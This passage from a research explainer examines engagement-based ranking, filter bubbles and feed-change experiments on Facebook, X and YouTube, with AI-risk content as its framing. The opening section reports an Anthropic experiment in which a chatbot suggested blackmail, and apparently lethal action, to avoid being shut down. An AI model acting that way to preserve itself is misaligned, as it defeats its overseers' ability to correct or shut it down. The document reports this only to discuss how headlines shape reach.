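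### "Blackmail" becomes "murder"

Drew Spartz of the channel Species told a room of creators in Berkeley about changing the title of one of his videos, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The video, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and by his account the video went on to pass 10 million views.

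In terms of the formula, the new title probably raised the chance that people with no interest in AI research would click. Millions of people already watch videos about murder, whereas blackmail by a chatbot is an odd story about office software. The video must also have kept enough of the new viewers watching, because a platform that predicts watch time would soon stop recommending a video that people abandoned after ten seconds.

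Spartz's example is a single success story. Interest in the experiment may have grown for other reasons between the two titles, and creators rarely give talks about title changes that made no difference. The AI in Context team, comparing its own videos, guessed that grabby words don't necessarily do better. A fairer test would show each title to randomly chosen viewers during the same week.

The gain in reach is large even if the title caused only part of it. The video got ten million views, more than the AI 2027 film had by the end of 2025, and many of its viewers would never open a paper from an AI company. Anyone who watched the whole video could learn what the experiment involved.

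The loss of accuracy is harder to measure. The murder in Spartz's title came from the paper, but he had to dig for that detail, so making it the headline misleads people about how important it was to the research. The title also makes an experimental result sound like a crime, though nobody died. People who watched the video could correct that impression, but people who only saw the title could not. If one in twenty displays of the title led to a view (an invented rate), 10 million views would mean that YouTube displayed it about 200 million times, 190 million of them without a view.

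The first title wasn't neutral either, since "blackmail" is a striking word for something a chatbot suggested in a test. A defender of the second could say that a frightening title gets newcomers to hear the careful part. That defence is reasonable if the video contains a careful part and most viewers reach it, which a view count doesn't measure. Spartz himself said that the stories of AI disaster he now tells evoke "the most primal caveman emotion."

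### What people respond to and what they say they want

It is easier to test whether feeds favour emotional posts in general than whether they favour any one title. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) audited Twitter, as X was then called, in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and answered questions about each one.

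Comparing the two lists separates the effect of the ranking from people's choice of whom to follow. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers typically vary. A positive number means the algorithm's picks had more of whatever was measured.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | 0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | 0.23 |
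| Sadness expressed in the tweet | 0.22 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | 0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 |
| Anxiety the reader felt | 0.12 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | 0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Most of these effects are modest, but they all come from ranking alone. The effect on anger was by far the largest, and among political tweets the difference in expressed anger reached 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, yet the last two rows show that participants liked its choices only slightly more overall than the plain list of newest tweets, and liked its political choices less.

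The study covered tweets on every subject and included extra questions about those that participants marked as concerning a political or social issue. It did not analyze tweets about AI separately, so applying its results to AI risk is an inference. The result for anxiety is probably the most relevant, since it covers all subjects and warnings about extinction express anxiety. It is less clear whether users would want to see such warnings, because the results for political and non-political tweets were opposite, and a post demanding a ban on superintelligence might seem political to one reader and scientific to another.

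The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and X has since rebuilt its system. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet and 54 times as much as a like, according to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. In August 2026, a reply counted 10 times as much as a like. Because angry people often reply, the newer formula might favour anger less.

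A newer audit suggests that the problem persisted. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 715 American X users fill in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They compared the posts in each person's For You feed with those from accounts the person followed. For You gave more prominence to posts that clashed with the user's values. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the researchers' explanation is that people often reply to posts they object to. Replies made up under 7% of interactions, but the algorithm learned a great deal from them.

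Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was no longer true. He wrote that X knew angry replies were bringing people more such posts, and that it had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows a smaller change. It adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two accounts follow each other, which makes a reply count four times as much. A stranger's post keeps its reply weight of 5, but friends' posts move up the feed and leave less room for it. An alarming post about AI from an unknown creator may therefore reach fewer newcomers than before the change, even if many of them would argue with it.

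Platforms could rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a related idea in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, by letting users set the weight of different values. Their feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones.

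Ranking posts about AI risk by what users say they want to see would probably help the researcher's thread reach Ines and reduce the pressure to write titles like Spartz's. It might not help with Tom. If X asked him whether he wanted posts about AI training, he would probably say no, and he would see neither the clip nor the explainer.

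## Do algorithmic feeds narrow what people encounter?

A ranking formula like X's can show a careful explainer to someone who follows AI news and an alarming clip to a football fan. If feeds sort people this way on a large scale, each person may see a narrower range of content than before. Researchers have tested this by recording what people see online and by using automated accounts to collect recommendations. Almost all of their evidence concerns news and party politics, mostly in the United States, so applying it to AI risk is an inference.

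Narrowing can mean that each person sees less varied content (lower within-user diversity) or that people's content differs more from one another's (higher between-user diversity). If a whole country watches the same evening bulletin, with items on war, football, science and the weather, within-user diversity is high and between-user diversity is zero. If each household instead received a bulletin on only its favourite subject, within-user diversity would fall sharply and between-user diversity would rise sharply. People who worry about filter bubbles usually have both changes in mind, but one can happen without the other.

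### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

The best-known study, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), tracked news links from July 2014 to January 2015 among 10.1 million American users who had stated a political leaning on their profiles. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked for Facebook, used software to pick out "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and kept the 226,000 links that at least 20 of the users had shared. They scored each link by the average leaning of the people who shared it. A link that appealed mainly to conservatives counted as cross-cutting for a liberal, and vice versa.

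They could then compare what friends shared, what appeared on the user's screen and what the user clicked.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if links came from random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of links from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Further reduction by Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction by the user's own clicks | 6% | 17% |

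The last two rows show relative reductions. If friends had shared one cross-cutting link and one like-minded link, a liberal was 8% less likely to see the cross-cutting link than the like-minded one. That would lower the cross-cutting share of a liberal's feed from 24% to about 22.5%.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than ranking did. This was true for conservatives, but ranking had a slightly larger effect among liberals. The make-up of people's friend networks mattered more than either, especially for liberals.

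The three causes are hard to separate completely. Facebook's ranking took account of the links a user had clicked before, so part of its effect came from earlier choices. Facebook's software also suggests friends. Messing, one of the three researchers, acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the paper's emphasis on individual choice had ignored this. The researchers also adjusted the click figures for a link's position in the feed, so neither row would show any effect of placing cross-cutting links lower down.

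The users studied were also unusual. The team's follow-up, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), reports that only 25% of active American adults on Facebook stated an identifiable leaning. Those who did logged in more often than other users and were more likely to be men, and the team thought they were probably more interested in politics.

Some accounts misreport the study. The summary that *Science* printed with the paper gives the reduction from ranking as about 15% and from clicks as 70%, but neither figure matches the paper. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, give the reduction from users' own selection as 15–20%, which is close for conservatives but about three times too high for liberals.

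### Further apart, but with more variety

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied news reading across platforms, using browsing records from March to May 2013 that 1.2 million Americans had agreed to share through a Microsoft toolbar for Internet Explorer. They focused on the 50,383 people, about 4% of the total, who read at least ten news articles and two opinion pieces in those three months.

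They gave each of 100 popular news sites a score, the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. CNN scored 0.42, The New York Times 0.31 and Fox News 0.59. A reader's own score is the typical score of the sites that person reads, and segregation is the typical distance between two randomly chosen readers:

segregation = √2 × (standard deviation of readers' scores)

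Overall segregation was 0.11, the same as the gap between CNN and The New York Times. Segregation varied with how people arrived at an article.

| Route to the article | Segregation, news | Segregation, opinion | Share of news reading | Share of opinion reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the news site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% | 67% |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% | 23% |
| Social media and web email | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% | 10% |
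| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Search and social media were associated with greater ideological distance between readers, especially for opinion pieces. But readers also encountered a wider range of outlets through them than through direct visits, and slightly more from the other side.

Social media can widen the gap between readers while broadening what each of them sees. For example, two hypothetical readers, Ann and Bob, each read one news site when they go to sites directly, hers scoring 0.45 and his 0.50. On social media, Ann sees articles from sites scoring 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and Bob from sites scoring 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. The gap between their average scores grows from 0.05 to 0.15, but each now sees three sites instead of one. A researcher who measured only the gap would report that social media divides readers, while one who measured only the range would report that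 it broadens what they see.

In Flaxman and colleagues' data, about 78% of readers got most of their news from a single publication. When non-centrist readers read a partisan article, it came from the other side less than 5% of the time. The researchers attributed this lack of variety mainly to readers' habit of going directly to news sites, which involves no feed. They could not tell whether software, like-minded friends or readers' own choices caused the extra ideological distance on social media.

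These results come from desktop computers in 2013, when only about one in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to serious news. The researchers warned that the pattern might differ for people who seldom read news and get what little they see from social media.

### Outlets or individual stories

A much larger Facebook study came out of a partnership between outside academics and the company during the 2020 election. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used combined data on 208 million American users to compare all the political news that could have appeared in their feeds with what did appear and what they then engaged with. Ideological segregation was high and rose at each step. The researchers also found a large segment of the news that only conservatives consumed, which had no liberal equivalent and contained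 most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false.

Lazer attributed much of the segregation to Facebook's pages and groups rather than to posts between friends, according to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*. The 2015 study examined only links that friends shared, so it did not cover pages and groups.

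The study measured segregation on an index from 0, when liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, when they share none. Segregation rose after ranking. Messing disputed this apparent evidence of a filter bubble in a letter to Science, pointing out that the rise appears when the researchers score whole websites but disappears when they score individual links.

Suppose liberals' friends share five left-wing YouTube videos and five articles from a left-wing site, while conservatives' friends share five right-wing YouTube videos and five articles from a right-wing site. If the index is calculated by link, it is 1, because the two groups have no links in common. If it is calculated by website, it is only 0.5, because both groups use YouTube. If the ranking software then drops every YouTube link, the website index jumps from 0.5 to 1, even though the two groups were already seeing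 entirely different stories. Messing suggests that something like this happened, perhaps because links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit ranked poorly.

Messing's argument about measurement is strong, and González-Bailón's team had themselves written that focusing on websites probably understates segregation. Messing has a stake in the question, since he co-wrote the 2015 study and worked at Facebook until January 2020. His reading also doesn't rule out an effect of ranking, because the absence of any overall effect comes from averaging a slight rise in segregation for links from users and pages with a fall for links in groups. Both sides agree that segregation on Facebook was high, and scoring by link makes it look much higher. The same measurement problem affects Flaxman's figures, which are based on whole outlets.

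*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by another team from the partnership, measured how much of people's feeds came from their own political side. The team used Facebook's software to estimate the leaning of every adult American user, then scored each page by the leaning of the people who followed or shared it. In 2020 the median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources, more than three times the 14.7% from the opposing side, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook* from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. The remaining third came from sources with no clear leaning.

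### YouTube's recommendations against viewers' choices

The main worry about YouTube has been that its recommendations lead people towards extreme videos. Observing viewers isn't enough to test this, because someone who watches a string of partisan videos may have followed YouTube's suggestions or sought the videos out. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate these two explanations. Their bots first followed real users' viewing histories. Then one bot continued with the user's history while others switched to a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top video in the sidebar or picking a random video from the homepage.

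The bots that relied on recommendations watched a more moderate mix of videos than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots switch from partisan to moderate videos. YouTube's sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the earlier preference within about 30 videos, however long the partisan history, while the homepage adjusted more slowly. The researchers concluded that viewing mostly reflects preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and that recommendations have, "if anything, a moderating role".

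That conclusion depends on what the recommender is compared with. Its suggestions can be more moderate than what an enthusiast for partisan videos would choose and still introduce such videos to someone who would otherwise have watched none. The real users' histories may also include videos that YouTube suggested, so the "preference" inferred from them may partly reflect the platform's influence.

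*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* reports a 2023 audit with simulated partisan users. YouTube mainly recommended videos that matched the users' leaning but also recommended some from the other side. Recommendations became more extreme as the users kept watching, but the researchers judged the increases small. Two of the audit's figures would suggest opposite conclusions if reported alone. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, but more than 32% of the simulated users encountered at least one.

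Older research was more alarming. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found seven studies of extremist videos, six of which implicated the recommender, though the studies' methods differed greatly. One study reported that users could reach extremist content within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, but this doesn't show how many users do.

Annie Chen and colleagues instead used a browser plug-in to record what participants watched and what YouTube recommended to them. According to the review, 9.2% of participants viewed a video from an extremist channel, and 22.1% viewed one from a wider network that ranges from white nationalists to conservative and libertarian commentators. These figures measure viewing, and recommendations are only one way to reach a video. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization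 effects* also stresses subscriptions and links from other websites in its discussion of Chen's research.

The answer varies with the method. Researchers who map the links between videos tend to find routes to extreme content, while those who compare recommendations with people's own viewing tend to find that people choose more extreme videos than the software recommends. None of these audits tested whether there is a similar rabbit hole for AI risk, in which a viewer of one cautious interview would soon be shown nothing but predictions of extinction.

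### Short videos and simulated viewers

On Facebook in 2014, researchers could compare a person's feed with what their friends had shared. Short-video apps lack this baseline because they fill most of the feed with videos from strangers and personalize it mainly according to how long people watch. Researchers therefore often start with a new account and measure how the feed changes.

*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recommendations narrow on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. The researchers recorded two users watching 1,719 short videos and had an automated interviewer ask them about their tastes. They then trained an AI model to imitate each person, including how long that person would watch a given video. They ran the two imitations on new Bilibili accounts and counted the number of categories in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, that number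 had fallen by 20% for one simulated user and 40% for the other.

They also tested whether a user could get out of a narrowed feed. After 400 interactions, each imitation reversed its behaviour, watching only a moment of videos it would have watched for a long time, and vice versa. The researchers scored the change in the mix of categories from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different).

| Platform | First simulated user | Second simulated user |
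|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

On Douyin, the second user's feed hardly changed after the reversal. On Bilibili, the first user's comedy videos dropped from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25%, and science, which had been the second-largest category at 7%, fell out of the top ten.

Unlike a real person, the same simulated user can be run through two scenarios, one in which it keeps its habits and one in which it reverses them. The method also doesn't put real viewers' privacy at risk or require the platform's cooperation.

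The study's weak point is how closely its simulated users resemble real people. The first real user watched each video for 7.8 seconds on average, and the trained model's predictions were off by an average of 5.1 seconds. The second user watched for 21.9 seconds on average, and the predictions were typically off by 19.1 seconds, no better in seconds than those of a generic model that had not been trained on that user's behaviour. The simulated users also could not get bored and close the app, hear about a subject from a friend, or search for something new. Because the study modelled only two people, it cannot show how common a 40% fall is. Zhao and colleagues list adding more users and platforms as their next step.

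Even a realistic fall in diversity may not be a sign of confinement. A new account starts with a general mix, so the mix should shrink as the software learns what the viewer likes. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, argue that the usual measures confuse this learning with a trap. They propose comparing two simulated groups with the same tastes, one with instructions to explore and one with instructions to rely on the recommendations:

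escape potential = categories shown to explorers / categories shown to passive users

A value near 1 means that exploring makes almost no difference, so the bubble is severe. In a simulation of 200 users choosing films over eight rounds, changing users' behaviour sometimes affected diversity more than changing the algorithm did. Adding a little randomness to the recommendations did not help much, which is relevant to proposals to burst bubbles by mixing a few unexpected posts into every feed.

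How much narrowing a study finds also depends on how finely it categorizes content. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sukiennik, Gao and Li, who found a stronger filter bubble when they used finer categories. Suppose that in January a viewer's 50 videos include five about science, on volcanoes, vaccines, black holes, dinosaurs and AI. In June, five of 50 are still about science, but all five predict that AI will kill everyone. A count of broad categories would show no narrowing. The PersonaAct audit has this problem, because a label such as "Knowledge/Science" would hide any change in what viewers saw about AI.

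Newer recommendation software may behave differently. Older systems score each candidate item, whereas generative recommenders represent every item by a short code and write out the code of the item to recommend, one piece at a time. In a simulation published in June 2026, Yang and colleagues compared two systems of each kind, with 5,000 simulated shoppers choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys. Each shopper picked an item, the researchers retrained the systems on the choices, and the cycle repeated 15 times.

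The generative systems generally kept each shopper's recommendations more varied and took longer to make different shoppers' recommendations alike. They still narrowed in a less visible way, using a smaller range of codes over successive cycles. Systems that built their codes from shoppers' past behaviour narrowed more than systems that built them from the meaning of the item, perhaps because past behaviour is skewed towards items that are already popular. Larger models were better at keeping niche products in their recommendations. If this carried over to video, an unusual subject such as AI risk might last longer in a feed run by a large model. But people shopping for products don't behave much like people scrolling through videos, and products aren't meant to warn people, as a video about AI risk might be.

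### Narrower than what?

Much of the disagreement comes from what algorithmic feeds are compared with. The invented table shows how many of 100 items would be about AI risk for Maya, who is already anxious about AI, and for Tom, who uses X for football.

| What each person would see | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 30 | 2 |
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 12 | 0 |
| Only what they would pick themselves | 45 | 0 |
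| No platform, only television, newspapers and friends | 1 | 1 |

Compared with a chronological feed, ranking has narrowed what Maya sees, because one subject now takes up 30 of her 100 items instead of 12. It has still given her a broader mix than her own choices would have. The same software has shown Tom a subject that he would never have encountered through the accounts he follows.

Hosseinmardi's bots compared YouTube's recommendations with people's own choices, the comparison most likely to make a recommender look good when those people are heavy partisans. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, give another reason to doubt that people always choose variety. In late 2021 they had 102 Americans use a political news recommender. Half could only vote articles up or down, and half could also see what the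 system had inferred about them and adjust it with sliders. Both groups steered it towards less politically diverse news. Many people with the sliders moved from the extremes to the centre, which made their news more moderate but less varied.

A randomised experiment from the 2020 Facebook project compared the ranked feed with a chronological one. Messing reports that ranking showed people proportionally more from both like-minded and opposing sources, and less from moderate or mixed ones. For political posts alone, ranking reduced what people saw from like-minded sources. Facebook was probably giving political content little prominence at the time, so the experiment does not show what ranking would do on a platform that promoted it.

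The comparison with no platform at all is the hardest to make. Flaxman and colleagues asked whether "no platform" should mean a world where social media had never existed, or one ordinary person staying off it while everyone else joins. Newspapers might have kept more of their readers in the first case, while the person in the second would still hear about viral posts from friends.

Researchers do not always agree on exact definitions of echo chambers and filter bubbles, according to the Reuters Institute's literature review, which the Royal Society published. Two teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions about filter bubbles without disagreeing on any fact.

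### The measure that would matter for AI risk

Studies of political slant are a poor guide to exposure to information about AI risk, because the subject divides people more by interest than by party. A feed could contain equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing news and never mention AI. Flaxman's study may well also have filtered out stories about AI before measuring anything, because its software treated the word "technology" as one of the strongest signs that an article was not front-section news.

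For Tom, the useful measure is how exposure to posts about AI risk varies between users. It would record what share of people see any such posts in a given month, and how much of the total exposure goes to the most exposed few. If 1% of users received 90% of the posts, a campaign could collect tens of millions of views while most people saw nothing. The best comparison would be with a chronological feed, which would show whether ranking brings the subject to new people or shows more of it to those who already follow it.

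Maya sees plenty about AI risk, so a measure of variety within the topic should show whether her feed includes researchers who doubt the danger, or explanations of why experts disagree, alongside the warnings. Sorting posts into broad categories cannot show this. Researchers would have to sort them by the argument they make, as content analysts already do for newspapers and podcasts, and then link the posts to the people who saw them.

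Researchers have hardly taken either measurement, partly because they would need so many posts. The 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues collected only about 8,000 ranked tweets in all. If one tweet in 1,000 concerned AI risk, about eight of them would. A study of this subject would need far longer records from each person, and enough people like Tom to tell a feed that rarely shows the subject from one that never does.

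## What happens to people's views when their feed is changed?

Researchers change the feeds of a randomly chosen group, leave a similar group's feeds alone and survey both afterwards, because records of people's feeds cannot show whether the posts changed anyone's mind. The main experiments took place in the United States and measured views on party politics, and none measured views on AI risk.

Most experiments that change people's feeds track affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50.

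### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

For three months around the 2020 presidential election, academics and Meta staff changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

People given a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change reduced time spent by about 21%. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the reduction as 73%, mistaking the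 difference between the control group and the average user for the effect of the experiment.

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% less uncivil content, 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, which the ranking algorithm had apparently been limiting.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, led by Brendan Nyhan, reports a second experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 Facebook users. It kept the ranking but pushed down all posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. This included non-political posts, because the researchers thought these can also carry political cues. On a typical day, the average participant saw 143 posts from like-minded sources in the control group and 92 with the altered feed.

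| Share of the Facebook feed | Ordinary ranking | Chronological | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources on the user's own side | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Everything else | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |

Neither change had a detectable effect on political attitudes. Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. Nyhan's team looked at eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 on all eight. When participants saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to react to it, so the change did not fully remove their preference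 for such posts.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and lowered people's knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect polarisation. The most recently published paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), found that showing participants about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

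### How much the null results rule out

These results are strong evidence against large effects over three months. Dean Eckles, who studies social media experiments and used to work for Facebook, had predicted before publication that the true effects would be 0.02 standard deviations or smaller. In Eckles (2023), *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, he points out that the standard errors were 0.01 or more, so effects that small would be hard to tell from chance. In the unweighted results, he found one small effect of the chronological feed, which lowered news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations, presumably because people who spend less time on Facebook come across less news.

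The participants were also unusual. Meta advertised the reshares experiment to 14.6 million Facebook users, and about 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Participants in the like-minded experiment used Facebook more than other users and saw more content from their own political side, though the researchers weighted the attitude results to correct for this.

Meta's role is a further complication. The company could reject a proposed design on legal, privacy or practical grounds, but it could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

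The results have important limits. People with a chronological feed still had friends with ranked feeds, so ranking could influence what those friends shared with them. The experiments also only removed or reduced features of the usual feed. Nyhan's team avoided increasing like-minded content for ethical reasons, and warned that more of it might increase polarisation even if less of it did not reduce polarisation. They could not observe how years of Facebook use had already affected their participants.

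### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested the direction the Facebook project had avoided. Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage and recommendations collected from YouTube. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all.

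In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch videos. Liberals started with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one, while moderates got one or the other at random. After each video the site offered four more. In the slanted version, three leaned the same way as the last video and one leaned the other way. In the balanced version, two leaned each way. Participants could watch up to five videos, and could skip, like or save them. They then answered the questions again. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of videos instead of letting them choose. The videos either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, to imitate a "rabbit hole".

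CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* found that the slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their views on the two policies, their hostility towards the other party or their trust in the media. However, conservatives moved slightly to the right. The recommendations were more slanted than YouTube's own, so the result should also hold for the real site over a similar period.

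The main weakness of these experiments is their short duration. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, whereas a regular YouTube viewer may follow the same channels for years. In *YouTube's Algorithm and its Effect on Political Polarization* (Pavlak, 2025), Andrew Guess, who also led the chronological-feed study, said the team could rule out modest effects over the short term, but that working out the longer-term effects was "a big challenge." The experiments also could not detect effects confined to a small, susceptible group.

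The researchers assigned moderates a first video at random, and that video did affect their attitudes, although the recommendations that followed made little difference. The early push therefore influenced people without a firm position.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiment sorted posts by their content, whereas Nyhan's sorted them by the poster's political side. *Science* published the paper in November 2025 under a new title.

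Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to a server. There, a language model scored each political post for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these traits counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed the feeds, about a tenth of the posts that participants saw met this standard.

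After three days with unaltered feeds, the researchers changed some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from the participant's own side, an average of about 11 a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

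People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Chance is a less likely explanation for both results because the two experiments moved feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions.

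Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. This conveys the size of the effect but makes it sound more lasting than the evidence shows, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. The effects on mood appear to have been brief. People who answered short questions inside the feed were about five points less angry on a 100-point scale when their feeds had fewer hostile posts, and about five points angrier when they had more. Their answers to the survey afterwards showed no significant difference in the emotions they associated with using social media.

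The sample consisted of Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, a rule that excluded about a quarter of those screened. About two-thirds of the participants were Democrats. The evidence on whether such a change reduces engagement is mixed. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent or likes, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

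A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), found a smaller effect. It used a browser extension to alter feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the same election, and compared five alternative ways of ranking posts with the platforms' own. Stafford describes the five in *Another algorithm is possible*. One added news from factual and ideologically diverse sources, and another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. Two favoured posts that drew approval across party lines, and one of these also removed toxic posts. The last used posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties.

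On average, the five new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. Time on each platform changed by less than half a minute a day. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announced these results in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. However, only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for at least a week, so the results describe people who were willing to keep using it. The five groups had about 1,300 people each, which also made it hard to tell which ranking worked best.

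An outside researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought Piccardi's study helped reconcile the earlier evidence, because changing a feed's political balance often has little effect while reducing hostility has a measurable one. That is plausible, though the experiments also differed in platform, year and length.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the experiments so far either changed the feeds of people who were already used to an algorithm or put people on an imitation site for half an hour. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed.

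In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed (For You) and a chronological one (Following), so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's cooperation by paying people to stay on one feed. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Between July and September, 4,965 of them completed both surveys, which were about seven weeks apart on average.

Before the study, 76% of participants used For You, the default algorithmic feed, and 24% used Following, the chronological feed. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, which produced two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 580 were switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed where they were. Of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed where they were.

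The table shows the effect of each switch compared with the people who stayed put.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
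| Had a negative view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

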